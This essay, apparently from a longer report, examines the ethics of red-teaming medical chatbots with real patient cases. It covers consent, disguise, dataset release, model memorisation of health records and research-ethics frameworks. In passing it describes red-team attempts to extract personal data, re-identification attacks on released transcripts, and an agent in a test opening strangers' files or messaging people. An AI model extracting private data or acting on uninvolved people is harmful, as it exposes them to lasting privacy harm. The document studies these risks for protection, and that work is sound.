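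If the clinicians were using Anthropic's API, they could tell the patient that they will send a shortened version of her case to the company on 1 June. The company deletes most prompts within 30 days but can keep a flagged one for two years. Two graders at the clinic will read the case, and a reviewer at the company might. She can withdraw her consent until 1 June. After that, the clinic can delete its own copies but can't promise that the company will delete its copies.

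It is harder to tell her how likely someone is to recognise her. None of the tracing experiments gives a rate for a harbour pilot in a small port, and an invented percentage would mislead her. The clinicians could instead show her the text and ask who would know it was about her, since she can probably answer that better than any software.

Her consent wouldn't make it acceptable to leave her name in. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of ethics for medical research, responsibility for protecting participants stays with the researchers even after the participants consent.

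Her brother also has a claim to be asked, because the text reveals his risk of Huntington's disease. But the clinic can't ask him without disclosing that his sister came in. She could tell him first, or the clinicians could leave him out of the text and reduce the father's diagnosis to "a movement disorder", which would make the test less useful. If they do ask him, he needs the same facts as his sister, plus an explanation of what the text implies about his health. *Vibrio parahaemolyticus bacteremia in decompensated cirrhosis complicated by spontaneous bacterial peritonitis*, a case report about an infection linked to working with seafood, provides some precedent for asking relatives. It records written consent from the patient and the patient's sister.

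A developer that replays old conversations can most easily ask the chatbot's user for consent. The user would need to know that unreleased models may process the chat and that masking names may not hide who they are. They would also need to know whether contractors may read the chat, how long the company will keep it, and whether a later refusal covers earlier chats. Users learn little of this from a setting that is on by default. Even a well-informed user can't consent for someone else, so a doctor's agreement to share chats doesn't cover the patients in them.

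The test also carries risks for the twelve clinicians, because the provider's log links their accounts to what they typed. Before they agree to take part, they should know how long the provider keeps the log, who at the company can open it, and whether the clinic's managers will see each person's results. In a group of twelve, colleagues may recognise a tester by their specialty or phrasing. Testers can withdraw their results until the clinic pools them. A clinician whose employer has organised the test may find it as hard to refuse as a patient would.

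### What journals, psychologists and lawyers require

Medical journals have the most detailed rules, because they have long published individual patients' stories. Under *Protection of Research Participants*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), authors should leave out identifying details unless the details are scientifically essential and the patient consents in writing. An identifiable patient must see the manuscript first and should know if it will appear online. Authors also need consent if there is any doubt about anonymity. The checklist from CARE (2013), a set of guidelines for case reports, is simpler and asks for de-identified information and the patient's informed consent.

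Psychologists have more freedom. The current APA rule lets them use a client's story in writing, lectures and other public media if they have written consent, take reasonable steps to disguise the client, or have legal authorisation. A proposed revision, APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), would let them present such material for professional education with either written consent or reasonable efforts to anonymise it. The public could comment until March 2025, and the task force was still due to discuss a draft in August 2026, according to APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*.

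Neither version clearly covers a psychologist who types a client's case into a chatbot to see whether it fails, because that is neither teaching nor asking a colleague for a second opinion. Another rule in the 2024 draft fits better. Before adopting technology that collects personal data, psychologists would have to understand who owns the data and which companies handle it.

Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, a lawyer who needs a client's consent to use an AI tool has to explain why they want to use it, what kinds of client information it will receive, and how others might use that information against the client. Katten's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* points out that such opinions are persuasive but not binding. It also cites the Florida Bar, which recommends getting the client's informed consent before disclosing confidential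 information to an outside AI program. This guidance is for lawyers who use AI to help the client. In a test, the client takes on the same risk and may get nothing in return, so the reason to ask is stronger.

The three professions agree that vague permission isn't enough for an identifiable story. Where they accept disguise instead of consent, it has to hide the person's identity. They differ on how certain the writer must be that it does. A psychologist may rely on reasonable efforts, but an author with any doubt has to ask the patient. For a detailed case history, the tracing experiments give authors good reason to doubt that a disguise will work. They may also raise the standard for psychologists, because under the APA draft, what is "reasonable" depends partly on what the psychologist should have known.

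Disguise fails most often when the identifying detail is also medically important. ICMJE says that covering the eyes in a photograph doesn't make a patient anonymous, and neither does removing the name from a distinctive medical history. ICMJE also requires that changes to identifying details don't distort the scientific meaning. If the clinicians only want to know whether the chatbot raises the possibility of Huntington's disease, they can describe Ingrid Solberg's work as "a physical job". But to test whether it warns her against climbing a ladder onto a moving ship, they have to include her actual job, so they need either her consent or an invented patient who is also a pilot.

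The journal rules apply only at publication, which is too late because the test has already been run. The clinicians could adapt the rule about showing patients the manuscript by showing them the prompt before sending it. If they later want to publish, they would have to show patients the chatbot's answer and ask again, since the patients couldn't have consented to it before it existed. The January 2026 revision probably doesn't change this. ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI in publishing, but its summary of changes doesn't mention patients' consent.

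### Saying no to one's own doctor

A patient may consent because she likes her doctor or worries that refusing will affect her care. In psychotherapy, the request itself can do harm, since a client may start to wonder whether the therapist is interested in her mainly as material. The APA draft would require psychologists to tell clients that declining to take part in research won't affect their services. That assurance helps, but a frightened patient may not believe it.

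Someone outside the patient's treatment, instead of her doctor, could ask for her consent in writing and give her a week or two to reply. Her doctor need never learn her answer if a colleague selects the cases. This is difficult in a clinic where twelve clinicians are the testers, but a receptionist or a partner hospital could handle the consent letters.

A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that patients felt free to say no. In *The OR black box in urology*, 96.2 per cent of 316 patients at a university hospital agreed to video recording of their surgery, including every patient with cancer. The researchers suggest that people with a life-threatening illness may see the recording as a check on quality. They may also find it harder to refuse a request from the hospital that is about to operate on them.

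### How refusals change the result

The 12 urology patients who refused were 13 years younger on average than those who agreed, had no cancer, and were less confident in AI. Twelve refusals would barely change an overall error rate, but a larger number from one group could change it noticeably.

Suppose 60 of the clinic's 300 cases concern mental health, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 20 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. It then fails in 24 of the 300 cases, or 8 per cent. If 40 of the 60 mental health patients refuse consent and everyone else agrees, the clinicians would expect 16 failures in 260 cases, or 6.2 per cent. The chatbot would look safer than it is because all the refusals came from the group it served worst.

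The clinicians can correct for this by giving each mental health case three times the weight, which brings the estimate back to 8 per cent. But this works only if the 20 patients who agreed resemble the 40 who refused. The estimate is also imprecise, because four failures in 20 cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6 to 44 per cent.

### People who cannot be asked

A person in a suicidal crisis can't weigh a provider's retention policy, but the clinic can wait to ask for consent until the patient has recovered. For young children and for adults who lack the capacity to decide, a parent or legal representative usually has to agree. The APA draft also expects psychologists to explain the plan to the person and seek that person's own agreement as far as possible. A parent's consent justifies less than it seems to, because a case about a 12-year-old's self-harm may still be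 in circulation when the child is 30.

When a patient has died, case-report authors usually ask the family for consent. *Delivering Trauma-Informed Care in a Hospital Ward for Older Adults With Dementia* presents four cases. The next of kin consented to three, but the fourth patient had died and the researchers couldn't reach the family, so they removed far more detail from that case. An ethics committee had approved the study. Asking the family first, and removing more detail if they can't be reached, is a sensible approach for a clinic.

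Leaving out the patients a chatbot could hurt most would protect their records, but it would also leave the chatbot untested on them. Invented cases are the better choice for most such tests.

### Withdrawing after the test has begun

Once the provider has received a case, withdrawing consent can stop further use but can't undo the disclosure. The clinic can delete its copies, leave the case out of its results, and ask the provider to delete the prompt, but it can't retrieve copies that have already spread. An honest consent form would therefore give a date after which withdrawal is only partial, and the clinic could wait a few weeks between asking for consent and sending the case to allow time for full withdrawal.

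De-identification makes withdrawal harder. If the clinicians destroy the list that links "Patient 17" to Ingrid Solberg, they may not be able to find her case when she calls to withdraw. A similar problem arose in *Walking Distance and Interlimb Gait Differences Across 51 kg of Weight Loss*, a case report on a patient with a knee replacement. The authors wanted to add the patient's perspective, but asking for it would have breached the conditions under which they received the de-identified data. The clinic could keep its list locked away until the deadline for withdrawal and then destroy it.

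### What patients say they would accept

Many people accept the use of their medical information for AI, and even more want to be told about it. *Perspectives of Black, Latinx, Indigenous, and Asian Communities on Health Data Use* reports on 199 people in the United States. It found that 64.3 per cent were comfortable with their medical information helping to build AI tools, 91 per cent wanted notice of such use, and 83.4 per cent thought they should receive compensation. At least 55 per cent must have both been comfortable with the use and wanted notice, so many of those who wanted notice did not object to the use itself.

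People are more willing to share some kinds of data than others. In a South Korean survey, *Advancing artificial intelligence ethics in health and genomics*, 72.8 per cent of respondents would share their medical records with third parties for health AI, while 64.1 per cent would share genetic data. Among those reluctant to share genetic data, about one in ten worried most about someone monitoring the genetic traits of individuals and their relatives. Ingrid Solberg's case contains both medical and genetic information.

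Who receives the data matters too. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, some patients saw no need for consent, some wanted to give it once, and others every time. Patients cared more about consent when outside organisations might receive their data. *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research* describes eight British focus groups whose participants trusted universities more than companies, but would accept a company's involvement if it clearly benefited patients. They also doubted that anonymisation would protect people with rare conditions, which is consistent with the experimental evidence.

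Most of these researchers asked about building AI or using it in care, which is different from pasting a patient's history into a commercial chatbot to see whether it gives bad advice. Patients might prefer this use because its purpose is safety and the clinic needs only a few hundred cases, or they might dislike how much of one person's story it reveals. A clinic could easily find out by showing 20 of its patients an invented case and asking how they would feel about this use if the case were theirs.

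### Notice, panels and waivers

If the clinic can't get consent from every patient, it could write to all 300, name the provider and the date, and leave out anyone who objects. This keeps more people in the sample than asking each one to sign. Heseltine-Carp, Thurtson and colleagues (2025), in *Opinions of the UK general public and stroke survivors*, consulted 83 volunteers about a project that trains AI on the records of 118,736 patients. Nearly all accepted an opt-out, subject to conditions. But people who volunteer to discuss research are probably more favourable to it than most, and the paper cites a government survey in which 20 to 40 per cent of the public were sceptical about AI in health research.

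An opt-out suits some patients better than others. In *Perspectives on Health Data Sharing Among Patients*, a focus group of people with mental illness set stricter and more detailed conditions for accepting an opt-out than a group with physical illnesses did. An opt-out letter can also reveal to a spouse that someone is a psychiatric patient. A patient who never opened the letter hasn't agreed to anything, so the clinic should treat an opt-out as notice and still disguise every case.

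A panel of patients can review the plan before any letters go out. Its members might notice that a job title would identify someone, or that patients couldn't understand the letter. But they can't consent for other patients, and may not be representative of them. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* drew on 21 members of hospital advisory councils, of whom 17 had a university degree and 20 were White. They strongly agreed that all patients should know how AI is used (4.48 out of 5) but were close to neutral on whether patients need an opt-out (3.33). A clinic that relied on such a panel might conclude that notifying patients was enough, and never hear from those who would have refused.

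An ethics committee can also waive consent. This is an established part of research ethics, and *International ethical guidelines for health related research involving humans* (2016) devotes a guideline to it. The APA draft would allow archival research without consent only if psychologists protect confidentiality and have no reason to expect distress, legal trouble, or damage to someone's finances, job or reputation. A committee could reasonably waive consent for 250 well-disguised cases of back pain and high blood pressure. A waiver would be much harder to justify for a pilot whose career depends on steady hands, and the clinicians could ask her for consent.

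## What should happen to transcripts, and to personal data that turns up by accident?

Suppose the twelve clinicians finish their test and want to publish it. Releasing every prompt and answer would let another clinic check the grading and repeat the test on next year's model, while releasing only an error rate would require readers to trust them. But they can't undo a release, and the tools for tracing people from the text will improve.

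### The Anthropic Interviewer dispute

Anthropic (2025) published 1,250 interviews on 4 December 2025 to introduce Anthropic Interviewer, a tool in which Claude interviews people for 10 to 15 minutes. The company had recruited the participants through crowdworker platforms, and said that all of them had given informed consent to the research and to the public release of their transcripts. A dispute over the interviews began within a day, and several teams have since traced interviews in the set to named scientists.

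Li wrote to Anthropic the next day with the method and a few examples, and asked the company to take the dataset down, at least temporarily, explain the risk to the participants and ask for their consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of the raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described its redactions as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic then changed the dataset's description to say that the consent covered raw transcripts, and had done nothing further by 8 January 2026.

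Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026) reports that a spokesperson later defended the release. The spokesperson said that Anthropic had not attributed any response to an individual, and that the company follows rigorous de-identification protocols in research where people expect anonymity.

Anthropic has a point, because adults can agree to publish an interview about their own work, which puts them in a very different position from a patient whose doctor types in a case. But the interview script for the general workforce told people that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Anthropic kept the literal promise by attaching no names, but many people would take it to mean that nobody could identify them. The scientists Li traced were in a separate group, and it is unclear what they understood when they agreed,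 because Anthropic hasn't disclosed the full consent process.

The advice to leave out identifying information was also hard to follow. Li found that the AI interviewer's follow-up questions drew out details that identified people only when combined. Some participants expressed doubts about their own technical skills or criticised their colleagues, who hadn't given any consent.

Li's request seems reasonable, at least for the 125 scientists. Withdrawing the files would have made new copies harder to get, though it wouldn't have retrieved existing ones. Within about two months, Lermen and colleagues had, by their own count, traced more of the participants than Li had.

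Anthropic has since changed its terms. For interviews completed on or after 23 March 2026, it says it may publish de-identified responses, or share them with outside researchers and journalists, consistent with choices people make during the session. Those choices would be best informed if people made them after the last question, when they know what they have said.

### What other teams released

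Jiang and colleagues, who predicted patients' boroughs from scrubbed notes, released their code but no notes, even de-identified ones. Another hospital can run the code on its own records to test whether the result holds there. But outsiders can't check whether a campus name left in the NYU notes revealed some of the boroughs. That is a real loss, but the team could hardly have published the notes after showing how much scrubbed notes reveal.

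Red-team transcripts pose a further problem because some testers deliberately try to extract personal data. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes Anthropic's release of 38,961 attacks by crowdworkers and gives arguments for and against it. Other researchers could use the attacks to build safety classifiers, and few could afford to collect their own, since the crowdworkers alone had cost at least $60,000. But someone could also use the data to train a harmful model, and the transcripts might contain personal information.

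Anthropic warned the workers not to type in details about themselves and told them it might publish their transcripts without names. It then searched the transcripts for text that looked like addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and similar items, checked a sample by hand, and removed every match. In one transcript the model gave a name and address, and Anthropic redacted both even though the address didn't exist. Anthropic acknowledged that some personal information might remain.

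The dataset also gives each worker a number, so a reader can collect everything one person wrote. This helps researchers study how individuals attack a model. In 2022 Anthropic said nobody could identify individuals from the data, but that looks less certain now because the experiments on Reddit users show that matching gets easier as a person reveals more.

Later teams have screened more thoroughly or released less. *SWE-chat* (2026) contains coding sessions that developers had chosen to make public. It used a trained tagger to remove names and contact details from every message, then a second program to find passwords and access keys.

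*RealCompanion* (2026) is built from conversations on a companion app, which are likely to be far more intimate. The team rewrote every message to keep its meaning but not its wording, shifted the dates, and withheld the originals. This prevents someone from matching a message by its exact wording, but the person's story is still there. The team hasn't measured how the rewriting affects test scores, and outsiders can't do so without the original text.

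*TerminalWorld* (2026), a test of AI agents, draws on recordings of people working at a computer's command line. It publishes newly generated test material with a link to each source, rather than the recordings themselves, so its creators can remove an item if the source disappears. This comes closer than the other releases to letting people withdraw, though removing an item doesn't affect copies of the test that others have already made.

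### Attacking the data before release

A team can test how easily its data can be traced to participants by asking colleagues to try it first. In *Putting Privacy to the Test*, Jansen, Ulmann and colleagues (2026) propose a red team, which tries to identify the participants, and a blue team, which changes the data to prevent this. One person on each side is enough. The red team receives the data and any public information about the study. The two sides repeat the exercise until they find no further serious risk or run out of time.

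They tried this on a study of twelve privacy experts recruited on a freelancing platform. The data included the experts' backgrounds and their performance on communication tasks. The blue team began by replacing each participant's codeword with a random number.

The first attacker recreated the recruitment search on the platform, filtered for people with uncommon characteristics, and found four participants' full names. The attacker could confirm the matches because the participants had listed the study as work experience on their public profiles. The attacker could then see how well each had performed, along with details such as age that some had kept off their profiles.

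In response, the blue team replaced countries with broader regions, separated the demographic data from the performance data, and reported demographics only as group summaries. The study needed the demographics only to show that its two groups were similar, so these changes did little to weaken it.

A second attacker, working for about eight hours with hints from the first round, still identified two participants. The blue team had overlooked a list of their countries in the accompanying materials. The attacker also tried to match participation times to time zones and writing style to public profiles, but couldn't link either person to their performance with any certainty. The blue team then deleted the country list and the times. It kept the platform's name throughout, because readers need it to judge the sample.

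The exercise revealed a leftover file that a check of the main dataset would have missed. But Jansen and colleagues report no third attack, so nobody tested the final version. Both attackers were new to this kind of work, and an outsider with an AI agent might do better. A red team can use such an agent too, preferably one that runs locally.

The method also raises an ethical objection because it deliberately tries to identify people in order to protect them. Jansen and colleagues think participants should ideally learn about this from the consent form. In their case, participants had already consented to the research group seeing personal data.

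The twelve clinicians could give their draft appendix to a colleague who took no part in the test, and allow a day for the attack. The colleague should get everything the clinic plans to publish, including file names and the scoring sheet. Someone who grew up in the port would be especially useful, because they might recognise Ingrid Solberg from details that mean nothing to a stranger.

### Applications and summaries

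If an attack shows that a dataset is too risky to publish openly, the team can still give some people access. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people try to find out whether they are talking to an AI, divides its data by risk. Anyone can download the participants' written questions. Their voice recordings go only to vetted researchers who submit a short proposal. The terms forbid attempts to identify anyone, and the team doesn't release demographic details alongside individual questions.

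How well an application process protects data depends on the conditions it sets. *AutoRed* (2025) asks people who want its attack prompts to accept a responsible use policy, which may deter a university researcher but not someone who intends to break it. *Wiki-Talkie* (2026), based on Wikipedia discussions, requires applicants to give their identity and purpose. This creates a record of who has the data, and the team can remove a person's entries from later versions. But the dataset's Creative Commons licence allows anyone who receives a copy to pass it on. That may be acceptable for discussions that were already public, but an agreement covering patients' cases would have to forbid sharing and require each recipient to delete the data on request.

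The most protective option is to publish findings without transcripts. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer screen, keeps about half of its real recordings private and reports only overall results for them. If someone withdraws consent, the team can delete their recording, and the deletion is effective because the team never handed out copies.

Anthropic tried a much larger version in 2026. Researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, which evaluates AI models, each wrote questions about how people use Claude. Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per study. Software then grouped the answers and dropped any group that was too small. The researchers received descriptions and counts, but no conversations.

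According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company then gave a privacy team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to attack the results. The team didn't identify any users, but it linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to require larger groups in future. The audit is encouraging for summaries of this kind, but it is little evidence about transcripts, which contain far more information that an attacker could use.

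Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the text. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, the public collection of chats, but some that worked there gave misleading results on Claude users' conversations. Anthropic withheld one entire set of answers from the Oxford team because it suspected a faulty prompt. Outsiders also have to rely on the company to run the analysis and review the results before release.

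Summaries can still expose someone if the groups are small. In Anthropic's example, 70 per cent of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 per cent show medium, which reveals that the remaining one was high. If the clinic publishes error rates by diagnosis and the row for Huntington's disease contains one patient, her brother may be able to identify her.

The clinicians could therefore publish all the exchanges based on invented cases, but only grades and broad categories of error for the real ones. For each serious failure on a real case, they could write an invented case that produces the same mistake and publish that instead. Another team that needs to check the grading of the real cases could read them at the clinic under an agreement, if the patients' consent or a waiver allows it.

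### When a model repeats a patient's record

Even a tester who uses only invented cases can come across a real patient's details, because a model trained on health records may reproduce them. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested for this deliberately in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, using a model trained on MIMIC-IV's coded entries for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests. They gave the model part of a patient's record, without codes directly related to a sensitive condition, and had it continue the record many times. They flagged the case if the condition appeared in more than 30 per cent of the continuations.

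When the model had only basic demographic information, they flagged no one. When it had the first 50 codes, they flagged 202 cases for mental health conditions, and about 72 per cent of those patients had one. In MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says there is little risk if an attacker must already know a dozen of the patient's laboratory results.

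A model may also make a correct prediction through medical inference rather than memorisation. The model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a certain immune cell, which is a sensible inference. It also predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose record showed little more than some falls and a short hospital visit. To distinguish inference from memorisation, Tonekaboni and colleagues changed the patient's age and ran the model again. They treat a large shift in the prediction after a small change in age as a sign that the model has memorised a particular person. This is suggestive at best, because a doctor's guess would also change with the patient's age.

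*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* reports a more worrying leak. The researchers trained a language model on 378,035 identifiable notes from 192 small family practices, then asked it to write notes about particular patients. When they supplied only facts such as age, occupation and marital status, about 5 per cent of the generated text matched the patient's real notes word for word. When they supplied the patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and clinic, 96 per cent of the generated notes contained at least one copied passage, often from several visits.

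Someone who found Ingrid Solberg's appointment reminder might know most of those five details. When the model was given all five, its output separated patients who had had an abortion from those who hadn't with an AUC of 91, where guessing scores 50. For HIV, the AUC was 82. For similar patients whose notes weren't in the training data, the AUCs were about 62 and 50, so most of what the model revealed about the first group came from training on their notes.

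The researchers deliberately created a severe case by leaving the identifiers in the notes, using only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, and testing the model without the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. The rates therefore don't apply to commercial products. Copied text also isn't always private, as about 36 per cent of it was standard wording, such as a list of symptoms the patient didn't have.

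Their precautions are a good model for other testers. They did all the work inside a secure computing environment, and no clinical text left it. They graded the output with a version of GPT-5 that their institution had approved for patient data. They published the code, but every example in the paper is invented.

### What to do on finding someone's data

A team that is looking for memorised records can prepare like this, but most testers will come across personal data unexpectedly. Suppose one of the clinicians asks the chatbot for a typical Huntington's patient and gets a full name, a date of birth and a street address. The clinician should stop first, because a follow-up question could bring out more. The details may be invented, but the clinician should treat them as real until someone has checked. Whoever checks shouldn't paste the name into another chatbot.

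Next, the clinician should limit the copies by keeping the exchange in one file that only one or two people can open. The shared scoring sheet needs only a note that an answer contained a possible patient record. Posting a screenshot in the team's group chat or pressing the thumbs-down button would spread the details further.

The clinician should then tell the clinic's privacy officer, who can decide whether the law requires a formal report, and the developer, who may be able to stop the model from doing it again. The first message to the developer can describe the problem without the patient's details and ask for a secure way to send the example. Li similarly gave Anthropic enough to verify the findings but left names, prompts and code out of the published paper.

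Deletion should come last because models often give different answers to the same prompt. If the clinician deletes the exchange before the developer has seen it, nobody may be able to reproduce the fault. Once the developer has what it needs and no legal duty requires the clinic to keep the file, the clinician can delete it, along with the chat in the account's history. It is enough to keep a short record of the date, the kind of data and who saw it. The provider will handle its own copy according to its retention schedule.

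Tests with internet access can also affect uninvolved people, as happened in a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026. Testers can reduce this risk by limiting which sites an agent can reach and by giving it invented material. *GUIGuard-Bench*, for example, used AI-generated pictures for tasks that involved private photo albums. If an agent does open a stranger's files or send someone a message, the tester also has to tell the people affected what happened, because deleting the transcript doesn't repair the harm.

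## What should red-teaming borrow from research ethics?

The twelve clinicians probably don't need an ethics committee's approval for an internal check, and a company that pays for its own tests rarely needs it either. Both could still learn from researchers who study people, because red-teamers also expose a few people to risk now to get information that may help many others later.

### Principles written for medical experiments

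American research ethics rests largely on HHS's *Belmont Report*, which a national commission wrote in 1979. It followed the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from Black men with syphilis so they could keep observing the disease. The commission set out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who can't fully do so. The commission suggested that research volunteers may want more information than ordinary patients, because they take a risk that their own care doesn't require. By that standard, a letter about a chatbot test should explain more than a leaflet about a blood test. The commission let researchers withhold information only if disclosure would ruin the study, not if it would merely inconvenience them. Telling patients would seldom ruin a red-team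 test, since the chatbot will give the same answer whether or not Ingrid Solberg knows about the question.

Beneficence is the duty to avoid harm and to get the most benefit for the least risk. The commission wanted reviewers to check a project's assumptions before weighing its risks. The clinicians' original plan fails that check because cases they pick themselves can't give an error rate. Reviewers should also ask whether a project needs human subjects at all, which in a red-team exercise means trying invented cases first.

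Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits. In the nineteenth century, poor patients on hospital wards served as research subjects, while private patients received most of the improved care that resulted. The commission warned against choosing people because they are easy to reach, and AI developers face a similar temptation. OpenAI's replays used personal accounts and left out ChatGPT Enterprise, so business customers get a safer model without contributing their conversations. This is far milder than what happened on the hospital wards, because people with personal accounts benefit too, but the burden still falls on users who have no contract to protect them. In the clinic, a random sample is fairer than letting doctors choose, because doctors might well pick patients who seem unlikely to complain.

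### When the subject is a machine

Computer-security researchers found these principles hard to apply because their work mostly involves studying machines. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, adapted the principles for them. One of its examples is a botnet, a group of home computers that criminals control without the owners' knowledge. A researcher who studies the criminals' software could affect hundreds of thousands of owners, none of whom is a research subject in the usual sense.

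The Menlo Report therefore replaces the test of whether a project has human subjects with a test of whether it could harm people. A red-teamer couldn't avoid this test by arguing that the study is about the chatbot, not any patient. The test covers Ingrid Solberg, her brother, and a celebrity who the model falsely says has an illness. It also requires researchers to consider how criminals might use their results. If the clinicians found a prompt that made the chatbot reveal other people's records, publishing it before the provider had fixed the fault could help thieves.

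Dittrich and colleagues added a fourth principle, respect for law and public interest, which has two parts. Compliance means finding out which laws and contracts apply, including the provider's terms, and designing the test to fit them. Transparency and accountability mean explaining why the test needs the data, recording how the team weighed the risks, and taking responsibility for the result. A textbook section, *Respect for Law and Public Interest*, suggests asking whether you would be comfortable seeing your procedures on the front page of your home-town newspaper. For the clinicians, the headline might be "Clinic sent patients' histories to chatbot company". This check is crude, because a careful project can look bad in a headline. But it would expose a plan that depends on patients never finding out.

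The Menlo Report advises ethics committees to judge a project's risks against those that people already face in everyday computer use. This advice transfers badly to red-teaming. Some doctors already paste patients' details into chatbots without permission, so a clinic could use the comparison to excuse almost anything. That practice is a poor baseline because patients never accepted it.

### What red-teamers do now

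The best evidence on how people make red-team datasets comes from 22 interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues. All 22 practitioners had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. None had worked with an expert from outside computing on red-teaming. Nineteen studied only single messages, although details spread over several turns of a conversation can identify someone.

The practitioners mostly judged harm to users in general and seldom asked which groups a failure would affect. Those who reused a dataset tended to accept its definition of harm. The paper reports no findings on consent, privacy or deletion, so we don't know how well the practitioners protect the people in their data. They would have had little help from colleagues trained in medicine or law. We also can't learn much about company teams from the results, because only three of the 16 industry practitioners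 the researchers invited agreed to take part.

One practitioner's lab lost access to OpenAI's API after the company flagged the lab's red-team study as a breach of the usage terms. This is another reason to get written permission first.

*Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China, including company staff. More than half had less than a year's experience. New testers are less likely to know when a case is too identifiable to send, so a team of new testers needs written instructions more than an experienced team does.

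Data & Society, a research institute, and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance studied red-teaming more broadly, through 26 interviews and three public red-teaming events. Their report, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues), describes four steps that most exercises follow. The organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to make it misbehave, and analyse the results. None of these steps requires anyone to ask whose data is in the prompts.

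The field's lack of agreed standards matters for ethics as well as science. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) raises the concern that some red-teaming is for show. If nobody has said what a test is meant to find out, a reviewer can't judge whether the test justifies using a patient's history.

Some red-teamers do go through full ethical review. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), the review board at KAIST, a South Korean university, approved an exercise in which people tried to provoke offensive answers about their own educational backgrounds. Participants consented to seeing such material, and researchers with training in counselling watched for distress and could end a session. The team de-identified the data immediately after collecting it. Most of these precautions protected the testers, but a test that uses patients' records needs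 similar care for the patients, who aren't taking part.

### Which tools transfer

Of the practices in research ethics, collecting only the data you need transfers best to red-teaming, because a team can do it without anyone's permission. This means using fewer cases as well as removing details from each one, though testers usually think only of removing details. If a clinic can answer its research question with data from 100 patients, it has no good reason to use data from 300.

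A data management plan, which records what data a project uses, where it goes, who can open it and when the team will delete it, also transfers well. Security testers already write something similar, called rules of engagement. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an article from The AI Research Center, describes a 2008 NIST template that covers scope, permitted access, data handling, emergency contacts and signatures. The article recommends starting with the decision the test will inform and naming the person who will make it. It also recommends fixing the limits and letting testers write whatever prompts they like within them, in response to some red-teamers' objection that rules make testers predictable. This seems right for the clinic, where testers could still ask difficult medical questions under a rule against entering a patient's name.

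Deletion dates work well for copies the team controls. Dittrich and colleagues recommend destroying risky data once a project has ended and others have had a reasonable time to check the results. The clinic can do this with its own files, but its contract determines when the provider deletes the prompts.

Incident reporting needs more adaptation. In a drug trial, a doctor can often see that a patient has fallen ill, but the harm from a leaked case history may come years later, as an unexplained job rejection, and nobody may connect it to the test. The Menlo Report acknowledges that it is unclear what would count as a "serious adverse event" in computing research. A red team therefore has to report exposures, such as sending a prompt that contains a surname, without waiting for evidence of harm. The Menlo Report also recommends preparing a contact list before anything goes wrong.

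Staged access helps much more inside the clinic than outside it. Each clinician can open only the cases they are testing, and graders can see answers without the patient's chart. But every case sent to the chatbot also reaches the chatbot's provider. The clinic can still send invented cases first, then a few real ones, then the rest.

Data use agreements transfer least well to red-teaming, because a small clinic has no leverage to change a chatbot company's standard terms. The clinic can still use these agreements with a partner hospital or an outside grader.

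Advance review can clearly work for red-teaming, as the KAIST exercise shows. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* reports that NIST also had its Research Protections Office review the red-teaming in a pilot with 51 red-teamers that ran from December 2024 to January 2025. But there are serious doubts about whether ordinary ethics committees should conduct such reviews.

### The case against ethics committees

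Delaying a test for ethics review can hurt people. Suppose a developer suspects that its chatbot gives ten users a day dangerous advice about overdoses. If the suspicion is right and a committee takes 60 days to approve a test, 600 users will receive that advice before the developer can confirm the problem. On this view, the principle of beneficence is itself a reason to skip the review.

Complaints that ethics review is slow are common. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) draws on workshops with 42 people from public and private research institutions, and on eight interviews. People who had developed ethics reviews in industry said that traditional reviews could be too slow for product development. The institute also cites cases of researchers abandoning projects because of delays. In *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025), researchers who measure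 how the internet works also described review as slow and advised talking to the committee very early.

A slow committee may also miss the main danger. Members are often unpaid volunteers, and many committees lack people who understand AI. One internet researcher's committee concentrated on the risks typical of psychology experiments and overlooked the danger that a measurement could cause legal trouble for people living under repressive governments. A committee reviewing the clinic's test might similarly focus on the wording of a consent form and never ask whether the provider keeps flagged prompts for two years.

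Even an expert committee usually considers only risks to research subjects. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a proposal for giving independent bodies a veto over AI projects, points out that such committees have no authority over how others use published research. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites image-recognition research that passed institutional review and claimed to identify gay people. Any harm from it would fall mostly on people who had never taken part.

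Most companies don't have to use these committees, and the ones they set up have other weaknesses. None of the corporate committees the institute spoke to had outside experts or lay members, so the company's own employees decided which risks mattered. Institutional pressure can also weaken a university committee. One internet researcher said they had "never seen one of those boards actually take a strong stance on ethics".

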